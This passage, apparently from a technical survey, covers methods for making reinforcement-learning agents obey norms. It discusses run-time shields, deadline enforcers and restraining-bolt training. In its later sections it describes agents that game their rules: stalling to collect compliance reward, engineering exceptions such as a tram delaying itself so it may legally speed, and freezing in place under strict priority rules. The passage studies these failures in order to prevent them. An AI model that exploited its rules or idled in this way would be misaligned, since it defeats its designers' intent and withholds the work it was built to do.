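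In the other test, an opponent patrolled the grid and the permitted risk was zero. The shield calculated risk as if the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, so its reward stayed low.

Shielding improved both safety and reward in these tests, partly because an agent that survives longer has more chances to learn the task. However, the conditions were favourable because the software generated the shield's model from the environment's own definition, so the two matched exactly. Nobody can build such an exact model of a real street. The program also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small environments.

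*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that looks ahead without a dynamics model. The agent learns from experience the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will end without a breach. In a simulated city with a school and a military zone, the shielded agent committed 87 per cent fewer violations during training than an agent that chose among the same manoeuvres without a shield. An agent trained under a safety constraint committed about six times as many violations as the shielded one. But the probabilities are learned estimates, so no theorem limits the risk when they are wrong.

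### When the agent is stuck or cornered

A shield that only forbids actions never makes the agent finish its task. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress, which permits riskier actions, and restoring it once progress resumes. This would get a stuck robot moving again, but the robot may then take more risk because the rules are delaying it. A crowded crossing, for example, can cause the delay and also be where extra risk is most dangerous. Duties to act, especially those with deadlines, need a different kind of enforcement.

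Inside the winning region of a strict shield, a safe action always exists, but with a fixed limit on risk, the agent may reach a state where every action exceeds the limit. The MiniGrid software labels such a state dangerous and permits only the actions with the lowest risk, even though they exceed the limit.

With a post-posed shield, the user can choose the replacement action, such as the one with the lowest risk, the safe action with the highest Q-value, or braking. A fixed choice such as braking is easy to build and explain, but it isn't safe everywhere. On the traffic island, stopping is a breach when people are coming from either side.

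Choosing the lowest-risk action is also cruder than choosing the lesser evil, as the normative supervisor does, because the shield compares only the probabilities of breaking the specification, not how serious each breach would be. After a breach, a shield built from a single automaton gives no further guidance, because the automaton stays in its error state whatever the robot does next. This is the run-time version of a problem Neufeld and colleagues found when they put all the norms into one temporal formula.

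## Enforcing duties to act, with deadlines

After a collision, the delivery robot has sixty seconds to send a report. A rule layer can stop it from driving off or taking on another parcel, but that doesn't make it send the report. The robot can miss the deadline by doing nothing, which leaves the rule layer no action to block.

### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as the robot entering an occupied crossing. Every history that breaks it has a definite step at which the breach occurs, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, for example

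□(collision → ◇report)

A rule that a robot must eventually report can't be broken in any finite time, because the robot could still report at the next step. *Event Systems and Access Control* (2006) treats obligations as liveness properties to a first approximation, but adds that real-time deadlines are sometimes more natural.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that if a monitor can only halt the program it watches, it can enforce only safety properties. Because the monitor has no information about future steps and the program may stop at any time, the monitor can't allow a partial run that is acceptable only if the right step follows. In his example, a seller has taken payment for a service. The monitor can block everything the seller does next except providing the service, but the seller can stop, and the customer gets nothing.

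A deadline turns a duty into a safety property, because failing to act becomes a breach at a definite moment. But a monitor may not be able to enforce the duty by halting the program. Schneider considered a rule that nobody may wait more than a set time for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps, the monitor can halt the program before it reaches the limit. If the limit is in seconds, halting can't prevent a breach, because the clock keeps running. Freezing the robot after a collision would therefore guarantee that it breaches any duty it still has to perform within a set number of seconds.

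A shield for a reinforcement-learning agent can enforce a duty to act by removing options. The agent has to choose an action at every step, and waiting is one of them, so if the shield removes everything except "report", the agent reports. The duty needs a deadline, because without one, waiting one more step is never a breach and the shield never removes "wait".

### Monitors that insert actions

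Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They proved that these monitors can enforce some liveness properties. One example is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions while signalling that they succeeded, and releases them all once the program performs the audit. If the program never performs it, none of its actions takes effect, which complies with the rule because a program that does nothing needs no audit.

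This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, which an endless run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The audit rule is a renewal property because every beginning that includes the audit satisfies it. A rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property, because the program could always open a new file before closing the last one. There might then never be a moment when all files are closed and the monitor can release the actions.

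Holding actions back suits a database, where changes can wait until a transaction is complete, but a robot crossing a street can't delay its movements until the crossing is complete. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply, or postpone an action whose effect depends on its timing. For the robot, the monitor is useful because it can insert missing actions, though only those it is able to perform. It can't send a signed message without the secret key, for example.

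### The last moment for taking over

To interfere as little as possible, the layer should take over at the last moment when it can still send the collision report on time. If it sent the report immediately after every collision, it might step in when the policy was about to report anyway or had something more urgent to do.

Divide the sixty seconds into ten steps of six seconds each. The report is due by step 10 and takes 4 steps to deliver, so

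latest takeover = 10 − 4 = 6

If the policy has not started reporting by step 6, the layer sends the report itself, and it arrives at step 10.

Suppose the network is slow and delivery actually takes 5 steps. The report arrives at step 11, so the robot has broken its duty. The logic was correct, but the guarantee assumed a shorter delivery time. Allowing 5 steps would have prevented the breach, but the layer would then have to take over at step 5 even when the network is fast.

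The last moment also depends on where the robot is. Suppose it is beside an underpass with no signal. Once inside, it needs 2 steps to get out before it can transmit, so delivery takes 6 steps in all. At step t, the layer should permit an action only if the robot can still meet the deadline afterwards:

t + 1 + d(s′) ≤ 10

Here s′ is the state after the action, and d(s′) is the delivery time from that state. At step 3, the robot may still enter the underpass, because 3 + 1 + 6 = 10, but it must then turn round immediately. At step 4 the sum is 11, so the layer blocks the move. A shield can make this calculation with its usual backward search if its model includes a counter for the steps since the collision. When delivery times vary, the layer has to use the longest one to give a strict guarantee.

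### Enforcers that run on a clock

A monitor that runs only when an agent proposes an action will not detect that an agent is missing a deadline by doing nothing. EnfGuard, a tool that Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, therefore also runs at every tick of the clock. It keeps a list of outstanding duties and issues a command when the system is about to miss a deadline. In one example, event B must follow event A within 30 time units. If A happens at time 0 and the system does nothing more, EnfGuard issues no command until time 30, when it inserts B.

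Before running, EnfGuard checks whether it can enforce the policy. To enforce a duty to bring about an event, it must be able to cause the event, and the deadline must be finite. Otherwise, it needs another way to comply, such as blocking whatever triggers the duty. Hublet and colleagues prove that the system complies with every policy that passes the check. However, their model assumes that an inserted event happens at the moment of the command. If B takes 4 time units to complete, a command at time 30 is too late, so the policy's author has to write "within 26" instead. In tests on real and synthetic logs, EnfGuard's maximum rate was between 1,000 and 10,000 events per second, far more than the robot would need.

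Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, apply such enforcers to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One requirement, slightly simplified, is that a company must delete a user's data within 30 days of a request:

□(request → ◇[0, 2592000] delete)

The numbers in brackets set the time window, and 2,592,000 seconds is 30 days. The enforcer may cause deletions but can only observe requests. The law allows a company to use personal data if the person has agreed, so an enforcer able to create consent could satisfy the formula by recording an agreement that nobody gave. Basin and colleagues therefore let the enforcer block the use of data but not create consent. In an early case study, enforcement added at most 15 milliseconds of delay in three web applications, but that enforcer only reacted to events and could not have enforced the deletion deadline.

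Some deadlines vary from case to case. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) covers communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, where the time allowed for a decision depends on data in the request. The temporal logic it considers accepts only fixed time limits, so the researchers calculate each deadline outside the logic and attach it to the request. The monitor then only has to compare two times, but it cannot check whether the deadline was calculated correctly.

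### A fallback that can perform the duty

Software usually has a function for deleting a record, and doing so may take only one command. The method of Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) derives the required action from the policy and carries it out with the system's existing functions, so nobody has to specify a remedy for each duty.

Enforcing a physical duty requires a fallback controller that can perform the duty from any state in which the layer might take over. If a driverless car has to pull over, for example, its fallback must be able to steer as well as brake. The fallback also has to work despite whatever made the policy fail. If the delivery robot's main computer has crashed, the layer needs its own access to the radio and enough battery power to send the report.

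*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains the fallback as a second policy that learns only to avoid breaches, while the main policy learns to score points. In one test, the submarine game Seaquest, the agent has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. At each step, the program simulates 512 futures in a learned model of the game. Each future starts with the main policy's proposed action, then follows the fallback, and lasts 50 steps in total, long enough to pass the deadline. If the estimated risk of a breach is above 1 per cent, the fallback takes over.

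The table gives averages and standard errors from five training runs.

| Method | Game score | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 2,440 ± 400 | 17.9 ± 5.8 |
| Goodall and Belardinelli's shield | 2,700 ± 364 | 2.5 ± 0.7 |
| Earlier shield with a learned model | 2,480 ± 483 | 2.0 ± 0.8 |
| Penalties during training | 580 ± 54 | 1.9 ± 0.9 |

The new shield cut the violation rate by 86 per cent with no sign of a lower score. The differences between it and the earlier shield are within the margin of error. Penalties reduced violations about as much, but the penalised agent scored less than a quarter of the points of the agent with no enforcement. An agent may also have a low violation rate because it rarely picks up divers, so the duty seldom applies.

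These results come without a guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli proved a limit on total risk, but it holds only if the fallback is good enough from the start and the per-step risk limits add up to no more than the overall limit. In Seaquest, they allowed a 1 per cent risk at every step of games that could last 27,000 steps, which breaks the second condition.

### When duties collide

Suppose the robot has hit a parked bicycle and stopped on the crossing. It must clear the crossing by step 8 and report the collision by step 10. Clearing the crossing takes 3 steps and reporting takes 4. The robot can't do both at once because its radio link drops while it is moving.

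If each duty is considered separately, the layer can wait until step 5 to take over for clearing the crossing and until step 6 for delivering the report. But if it waits until step 5, the robot clears the crossing at step 8 and delivers the report at step 12, two steps late. The two tasks take 7 steps together, so the layer has to take over by step 3. The robot can then clear the crossing by step 6 and deliver the report by step 10. The layer has to plan for both duties together, because checking each one separately would miss this earlier takeover time.

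If the layer can't start until step 4, the robot will miss one of the deadlines, and a priority rule has to determine which. Clearing the crossing first makes the report one step late, while reporting first leaves the robot on the crossing until step 11, three steps too long. A rule that only counts breaches would treat these options as equal. The designer has to decide in advance which duty matters more, and perhaps how much each step of delay matters.

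A duty can also conflict with a prohibition. If people are standing in front of the robot, it can't clear the crossing without driving at them. The prohibition should take precedence, as prohibitions always do in Arkin's governor. EnfGuard can expose some conflicts before the system runs, because its check lets the enforcer either cause or suppress a given type of event throughout the policy, but not both. If one rule requires the enforcer to send a message and another requires it to block the same type of message, the policy fails the check unless there is another way to satisfy one of the rules. The policy's author then has to decide which rule should give way and rewrite the conditions.

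Always putting prohibitions first can make inaction seem safer than it is. A robot standing on the crossing breaches a duty, and Winfield's robot would have let the person fall into the hole by standing still. The rule layer therefore has to check "wait" and "refuse" for breaches, like any other action. Its interventions also take time, so if it keeps stopping the robot while people pass, the robot may miss its deadline even though each stop was justified.

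### Impossible duties and duties without a deadline

If the network is down for the whole minute, the robot can't meet its deadline however early the layer takes over. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shield that revises the specification at runtime when assumptions about the environment fail, and weakens the agent's goals only when necessary. For the robot, this might mean dropping the sixty-second limit and requiring a report once the network returns. The designer could also write this substitute duty in advance, to apply after a breach, so that a person chooses it.

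Duties without a deadline are harder to enforce. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a shield for learned policies that breaks a long-term goal into local requirements for progress. The shield needs a known map of the possible transitions between states, and it uses the agent's history to judge whether the agent is meeting these requirements. Designers can adjust how strongly the shield interferes while the agent is running. The shield could suit a robot that has to keep returning to a charging station, but a guarantee that a collision report will eventually arrive is too weak.

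## Training the policy to comply, and how it games the rules

The rule layers described so far correct an agent while it runs. A designer can also build the rules into training, so that the policy learns to comply. But this training penalizes breaches, and a capable agent may find ways to avoid the penalty without doing what the norm's author wanted.

### Restraining bolts

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in 2019, naming it after the *Star Wars* device that keeps robots obedient. A restraining bolt is a list of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward. The agent receives its ordinary task reward, plus a formula's reward whenever that formula is true of its history so far.

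Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use such a reward directly, because it assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Whether the delivery robot still owes a collision report depends on what happened earlier. The bolt therefore turns each formula into an automaton and runs it beside the environment. For the duty to report, the automaton needs three states: nothing outstanding, report due, and deadline missed. The agent then learns over combinations

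(q₁, …, qₙ, s)

where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ is the state of the i-th automaton. The automata store as much of the past as the formulas need, so a standard algorithm such as Q-learning works again. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, confirm that the best policy for this enlarged process is also best for the original task with its history-dependent rewards.

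### Why an agent paid to comply stalls

Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms. A robot complies with "If a person is on the crossing, do not enter" at every step while the crossing is empty. Suppose the delivery robot earns two points for every second it keeps this norm and, as before, loses one point for every second that passes. It gains a net point per second by standing at an empty crossing, so it puts off the delivery for as long as it can.

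Neufeld and colleagues worked through a case with the merchant from the earlier temporal-logic tests. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells. A norm forbids cutting wood, and every step without a breach earns r points. The merchant starts in a bandit area, ten steps from the end of its trip. Instead of finishing the trip, it could spend fifteen steps there on escape attempts that always fail, and then lose 50 points.

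To make the merchant leave the wood alone, r has to outweigh the 50 points for cutting it and the 100 points for selling it six steps later:

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103

To make it leave the bandits and finish its trip, r has to be small enough that five extra steps of reward are not worth the wait:

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 60

Both figures use a discount factor of 0.9, and no value of r satisfies both conditions. Changing the discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the task. In the researchers' experiments, agents rewarded for compliance got stuck in cycles.

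The normative restraining bolt penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance. Each formula specifies a violation and carries a penalty, so a norm that doesn't apply brings the agent neither penalty nor reward.

A violation specification stays true once the agent has broken the norm, so the automaton needs a way to detect the next violation. If the agent breaks an immediate obligation or misses a deadline, the automaton returns to its starting state. If the agent breaks a maintenance obligation, such as having to stand still until an officer gives the all-clear, the automaton goes back only one state, because the obligation is still in force and the agent can break it again.

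In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a bandit area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. It had to cross the first area, where it handed over its goods, then avoided the second. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area. An exception works as a reward that cancels the penalty. With a penalty of 100 for cutting wood and a reward of 100 for cutting it while carrying none, the merchant cut wood exactly once.

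### How large a penalty has to be

The researchers found these penalties by trial and error. In simple cases, arithmetic is enough. Suppose rushing the crossing gains the robot 10 points and causes a breach one time in five. With a penalty of p, the expected cost of rushing is p/5, so the robot stops rushing only if

p/5 > 10, that is, p > 50

In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of a breach, however serious the breach is. If the robot becomes better at dodging people and causes a breach only one time in fifty, the penalty has to exceed 500. Delay also raises the threshold. If the penalty arrives ten steps after the gain, as it might for a missed deadline, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 35 per cent of its value, and the original threshold of 50 rises to about 143.

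Alcaraz adds that if the task reward has no upper bound, no fixed penalty is certain to be enough. The size of the penalty stops mattering only if the agent learns the norms and the task as separate objectives and always puts the norms first. Neufeld proved that, for the agent trained on the normative supervisor's conclusions, multiplying every penalty by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are most compliant. However, always putting the norms first has its own drawback.

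### Computing the weights from a ranking

In the ordered version of the restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues published in 2025, the designer ranks the norms and a program computes the penalties. Each norm becomes a separate objective with its own Q-function, in which every breach counts as −1. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q_task(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N Q_N(s, a)

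where rᵢ is the weight, or penalty, for norm i.

The paper calls a policy maximally compliant if, in every state, it does as well as possible on each norm's objective. Its first theorem is that such a policy minimises, for every norm i, the expected discounted number of breaches:

E[Σ γᵗ · breachᵢ(t)]

Here breachᵢ(t) is 1 if the agent breaks norm i at step t and 0 otherwise. Because later breaches count for less, this differs from minimising the number of breaches. With a discount factor of 0.9, two breaches seven steps from now together count as 0.96, while one breach now counts as 1. A policy can therefore satisfy the theorem by postponing a breach, even when the delay leads to two breaches instead of one.

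A maximally compliant policy exists if there are no dilemmas, meaning that in every state at least one action is best for all the norms at once. The delivery robot faces a dilemma when it is stuck on the crossing with people in front of it, because no action is best both for clearing the crossing and for not driving at anyone.

Ranking the norms removes the need for this condition. Among all policies, the designer wants those with the fewest discounted breaches of the top norm, then among these the ones with the fewest breaches of the second norm, and so on. Such a policy always exists, and the program finds weights for it in three steps:

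1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that would be best under some set of positive weights.
2. The program selects the policy that respects the ranking.
3. It solves a linear program for the smallest weights that make this policy better than all the others.

In the main test, the merchant's more important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the less important one was to stay out of bandit areas. Every route crossed a bandit area. With only the bandit norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed one bandit area, gave up some resources to avoid another, and arrived before sunset. The computed penalty weights were 15.5 for the sunset norm and 57.5 for the bandit norm, so the more important norm had the smaller weight. A weight measures only the penalty needed to change the agent's choice, which depends on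 how much the agent gains from a breach and how often the breach can recur, so the norms' ranking can't be inferred from their weights.

For the two bandit norms that the team had tuned by hand, the program found weights of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the original penalties of 5 and 120.

Separate Q-functions also make it possible to suspend a norm after training by setting its weight to zero. In one test, an exception to the ban on cutting wood took effect after fifteen steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood at the second, and then obeyed the ban again. This avoids some retraining, but only for norms present in training. The Q-value estimates also come from behaviour under the old weights, so they may be inaccurate under the new ones.

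Computing the exact weights takes a lot of time and memory. The number of policies to compare can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Four actions and ten states already give more than a million policies, and every automaton multiplies the number of states. Computing the two weights for the sunset example took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

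### Restraining bolts for neural networks

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler replaced the table of Q-values with neural networks. They used two standard algorithms: deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The networks received 83 features of a Pac-Man game along with the state of each automaton.

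Computing exact weights for this game was infeasible, so the researchers searched for good ones. For each set of norms, a program tried 100 combinations of penalties. It trained five policies with each combination, played 1,000 games with each policy and scored the results. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trained every policy for that long would need about 2,500 core-hours.

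One norm forbade eating ghosts. A higher-ranked norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. When both applied, the best an agent could do was eat exactly one ghost. The table gives averages over 20 policies, each tested in 10,000 games.

| Norms in training | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which the duty to eat was missed | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 72.7% | 85.2% |
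| Ban on eating | DQN | 0.009 | Not applicable | 93.1% |
| Ban on eating | PPO | 0.005 | Not applicable | 89.2% |
| Duty to eat one | PPO | Not reported | 5.6% | 83.2% |
| Both | DQN | 0.09 | 40.6% | 18.1% |
| Both | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 81.7% |

The PPO agent came close to the ideal under both norms, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6 per cent of games. When the researchers added a duty to stand still for a move after eating a ghost, the agent broke that duty about three times in 1,000 games. The DQN agent handled the conflict badly and lost most of its games.

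The computed weights come with a proof that the best policy respects the ranking, but the search has no such guarantee because it only finds penalties that did well in sampled games. In the merchant's small world, where both methods work, the search found different weights but led to the same policy. This is reassuring, but it comes from a world small enough that the search wasn't needed.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on screen images. These agents ate a forbidden ghost about once in 1,000 games, but they failed to learn any set of norms in which the duty to eat conflicted with the ban. The researchers attribute this failure to the delayed penalty for not eating a ghost. The penalty for eating one is immediate, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, and the network has difficulty linking it to the earlier choice.

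### When strict priority freezes an agent

The 2026 study also dropped strict ranking, because under it even a tiny difference in how well the highest norm is met outweighs everything else. If a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions, the car never leaves the garage, since any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying there carries none. The passenger's journey and all the lesser norms matter only when the options carry equal collision risk.

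In one of Neufeld's earlier experiments, a Pac-Man agent that gave its norms strict priority played well in a miniature maze, but in a larger one it stayed at its starting position, where it had no chance of eating a ghost.

Neufeld and colleagues instead chose between policies by the score

average reward / maximum reward + Σ b^w(i) · complianceᵢ

where w(i) is higher for more important norms. The term complianceᵢ is 1 if the agent never breaks norm i and falls towards 0 as breaches approach the maximum possible. A very large b reproduces the strict ranking. The researchers used b = 10, which makes each norm count ten times as much as one a rank below it. A slight increase in breaches of the higher norm is then acceptable if breaches of the lower norm fall by more than ten times as much. In a test where the duty to eat a ghost ranked above a ban on eating orange ones, raising b produced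 marginally fewer missed duties and many more eaten orange ghosts.

Alcaraz builds the tolerance into the agent's choice of action. In the thesis's architecture, π-NoCCHIO, a "judge" decides after each action whether the agent has broken a norm. Models of the interested parties, called avatars, supply the arguments. If an autonomous taxi stops on the road, for instance, the taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt from the ban on stopping. The police avatar replies that the exemption doesn't apply when there is a parking space nearby. The judge puts these arguments into a graph and records a breach only if the ban still applies. After training, the operator can remove the avatars, which keeps each party's reasoning private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident.

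The agent learns one Q-function for reward and another for breaches. The strict version considers only the actions with the fewest expected breaches and takes the most rewarding of them. The relaxed version also considers actions whose expected breaches are within δ of the minimum. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected breaches and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the first. With δ = 0.3, the relaxed agent considers the first two and takes the second because its reward is higher.

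The margin also helps because learned estimates are never exact, and an agent without one may reject a good action over a meaningless difference of 0.001. But the margin applies again at every step, so small concessions can add up, as they can under a shield that limits the risk of each decision separately.

### Constraining each improvement to the policy

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the norms out of the reward altogether. They express them in expected act utilitarianism, a logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever follows from its best actions, judged by expected value. The content of an obligation is a temporal formula with a probability, such as

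P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

which requires the agent to reach its goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 85 per cent.

The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and then goes through the states one at a time:

1. For each action, it computes the probability of meeting the requirement if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
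2. It discards every action for which this probability is below the threshold.
3. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if that improves on the current one.

The algorithm stops when no such switch helps. Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the result is a local optimum, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would raise the reward. A policy that differs in several states might still be better. The algorithm found the best policy in a world with four states but settled on a worse one in a six-state robot grid. Making some of its choices at random helped it escape local optima. For a formula like the one above, it reached the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

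The proof appears to have a gap. The formula limits the risk of the whole trip, but the second step applies the same threshold to each state separately. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.4. Half of its trips end at a locked gate whatever it does. The other half reach a junction from which the current policy always succeeds, so the overall probability is 0.5. At the junction, the algorithm can switch to an action that earns more reward but succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, because 0.4 meets the threshold there. The overall probability then falls to 0.2, and the policy no longer satisfies the formula. Unlike restraining bolts, the method also needs the transition probabilities.

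### Repairing a finished policy

A policy fix makes a trained policy comply by changing as few of its decisions as possible. According to Neufeld and colleagues, Adam and Eiter's 2025 method treats compliance as a planning problem and uses an answer-set program to search for the smallest change. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues built such fixes into deep policies in a system called OFTEN-DEEPRL. Both methods need an abstract model of the environment and cover only maintenance obligations.

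When eating ghosts was banned, agents with policy fixes ate an average of 0.19 ghosts per game and OFTEN-DEEPRL agents ate 0.06, compared with 0.005 for PPO with a restraining bolt. All three won 88 or 89 per cent of their games. When only orange ghosts were protected, the breach rates were closer, at 0.05, 0.03 and 0.024 respectively. The restraining-bolt agents had more training data, while planning slowed each training step for the other two. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method makes better use of the same resources.

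### Norm avoidance

Suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. A policy rewarded for picking up passengers can hold the tram at a stop until it is late, pick up more people, and then speed legally. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this kind of norm avoidance is a common problem for methods that teach agents norms.

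Alcaraz noticed the problem while testing π-NoCCHIO. The thesis compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. It also distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking. A reward-hacking agent scores well on a flawed reward but fails at the task its designer intended, whereas the tram does its job in a way the designer didn't expect.

In the formal definition, an agent avoids a norm if an exception has suspended the norm, the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, and it has neither of two excuses:

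- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and no compliant route leads to the goal.
- The agent brought about the exception on a compliant route to one of its goals, and could not have reached that goal without doing so.

The printed definition requires both excuses at once, but the thesis's test cases make sense only if either one is enough. An agent is responsible for an exception if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. Under the "all-or-nothing" Pac-Man rules, for instance, an agent that deliberately ate a first ghost would be responsible for the permission to eat more, although the results didn't show that the agent had learned to do this.

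The thesis proposes three ways to discourage avoidance. Each ranks several objectives strictly:

- Lex first minimises breaches, then minimises the use of exceptions that the agent brought about itself, and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two objectives before reward. The agent should reach as many of its goals as possible, and then rely as little as possible on exceptions of any origin.
- Lex-O has the same order as Lex-C but forgives an exception that the agent brought about on a compliant route to another goal.

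Alcaraz tested them in six tiny worlds without any randomness, alongside an agent that only maximised reward.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Methods that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked. It is blocked, and there is no other route | Use the pavement | All four |
| The same, but there is a detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| An energy manager may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn too little from a shared pool. It can do so on purpose | Draw the full amount and do not buy | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
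| The same, but drawing less also helps the neighbours, which is one of its goals | Help the neighbours, then buy | Lex-O |
| A tram may speed if it is late. It can wait for more passengers | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The same, but serving a crowded stop is one of its goals | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

The reward-maximising agent was right once, Lex four times, Lex-C five times and Lex-O every time. The definition of avoidance also determined the test cases and the correct answers, so Lex-O's perfect score mainly shows that it implements the definition. The fourth case is debatable, and Alcaraz suggests that anyone who disagrees with the answer could use Lex-C. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a list of the agent's legitimate goals, so whoever writes the list decides which excuses are accepted.

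What counts as avoidance also depends on how the author writes the norm. The delivery robot described earlier creeps up to the kerb so that people hang back. If the norm is "do not enter while a person is on the crossing", this behaviour keeps the norm's condition from becoming true. The robot therefore complies without bringing about an exception, and none of the three methods would discourage it. If the norm is instead a general ban on entering, with an exception for an empty crossing, the same behaviour makes the robot responsible for the exception and counts as avoidance.

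A busy street would cause further trouble because almost everything the robot does there slightly changes the probability of some exception. When outcomes depend on chance, the thesis suggests a tolerance margin like the one in π-NoCCHIO, but it leaves open how to handle two agents that bring about exceptions for each other.

### Training with the rules and running without them

A designer might want to train an agent with a rule layer and then remove the layer to save computing time. Neufeld tested all four combinations of training with or without penalties from the normative supervisor and running with or without the supervisor as a filter. The experiments used a small maze with one ghost and a larger one with two, and each agent played 1,000 test games.

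| Penalties in training | Filter at run time | Small maze: ghosts eaten per game, games won | Larger maze: ghosts eaten per game, games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.851, 68.5% | 1.669, 90.8% |
| No | Yes | 0, 46.6% | 0.043, 91.1% |
| Yes | No | 0.142, 82.0% | 0.034, 91.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.001, 86.3% | 0.021, 90.4% |

In the small maze, the trained agent ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games without the filter and one with it. The filter alone had reduced the agent's wins there by about a third, and training with penalties eliminated that loss. In the larger maze, training alone did slightly better than the filter alone, probably because the trained agent learned to avoid some of the traps between two ghosts.

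Training can also miss distinctions that the filter handles easily. When Neufeld permitted eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the trained agent at first avoided both, because its input features didn't distinguish the colours. With better features it ate the blue ghosts, but also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. An agent with only the filter ate no orange ghosts.

These agents learned from penalties for breaches they were free to commit. A shield that blocks breaches during training removes that experience, and Alshiekh and colleagues pointed out that the policy can come to depend on the shield. Filtering during training doesn't seem to teach an agent to avoid traps either, since it made almost no difference to the number of ghosts eaten in the tests in Neufeld's dissertation. A designer who expects the rule layer to be switched off should therefore penalise the actions it rejects during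 training, and still expect more breaches once it is off.

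## Rules that depend on a neural network's reading of the scene

Neufeld's Pac-Man agents broke norms for several reasons, but never because a program misread the maze. The delivery robot's detector, the neural network that finds people in its camera images, will sometimes be wrong. In their 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues concede that a ready-made labelling function is a strong assumption for many real problems, and suggest that object detection could supply one. Whether the rules are applied correctly would then depend on how often and where the detector errs.

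### What a wrong label does to a proof

A theorem prover works only from the facts it receives. If the detector misses a woman on the crossing, the prover correctly concludes from those facts that the robot may enter. The log then records the robot's entry as lawful, and an investigator who has only the log will find nothing wrong.

If the detector mistakes a shadow for a person, the prohibition becomes provable and the robot waits at an empty crossing. A robot at the kerb loses a few seconds, but one already on the crossing can commit a real breach, because the prohibition stops it from driving on when it has a duty to clear the crossing. The sensors can also miss an event that should trigger a duty. If they don't register a bump, "collision" is not among the facts, and the robot has no duty to report one.

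### From a miss rate to a risk of breach

Let m be the probability that the detector misses the person in one encounter, and suppose the robot enters whenever the rules allow it. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n encounters is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one breach in 5,000 encounters is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent. A robot that meets someone at a crossing 14 times a day has that many encounters in about a year. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent would take a miss rate of about 2 in a million. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 1.5 million encounters without a single miss, because n encounters without a miss show only that the rate is below about 3/n.

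A conditional guarantee can account for this risk. If the dynamics model and the rules are right, the probability of a breach caused by a miss is at most n × m, here 50 per cent. This bound is looser than 39 per cent, but it holds even when misses are not independent. However, m must be the miss rate in the encounters this robot actually has under this policy.

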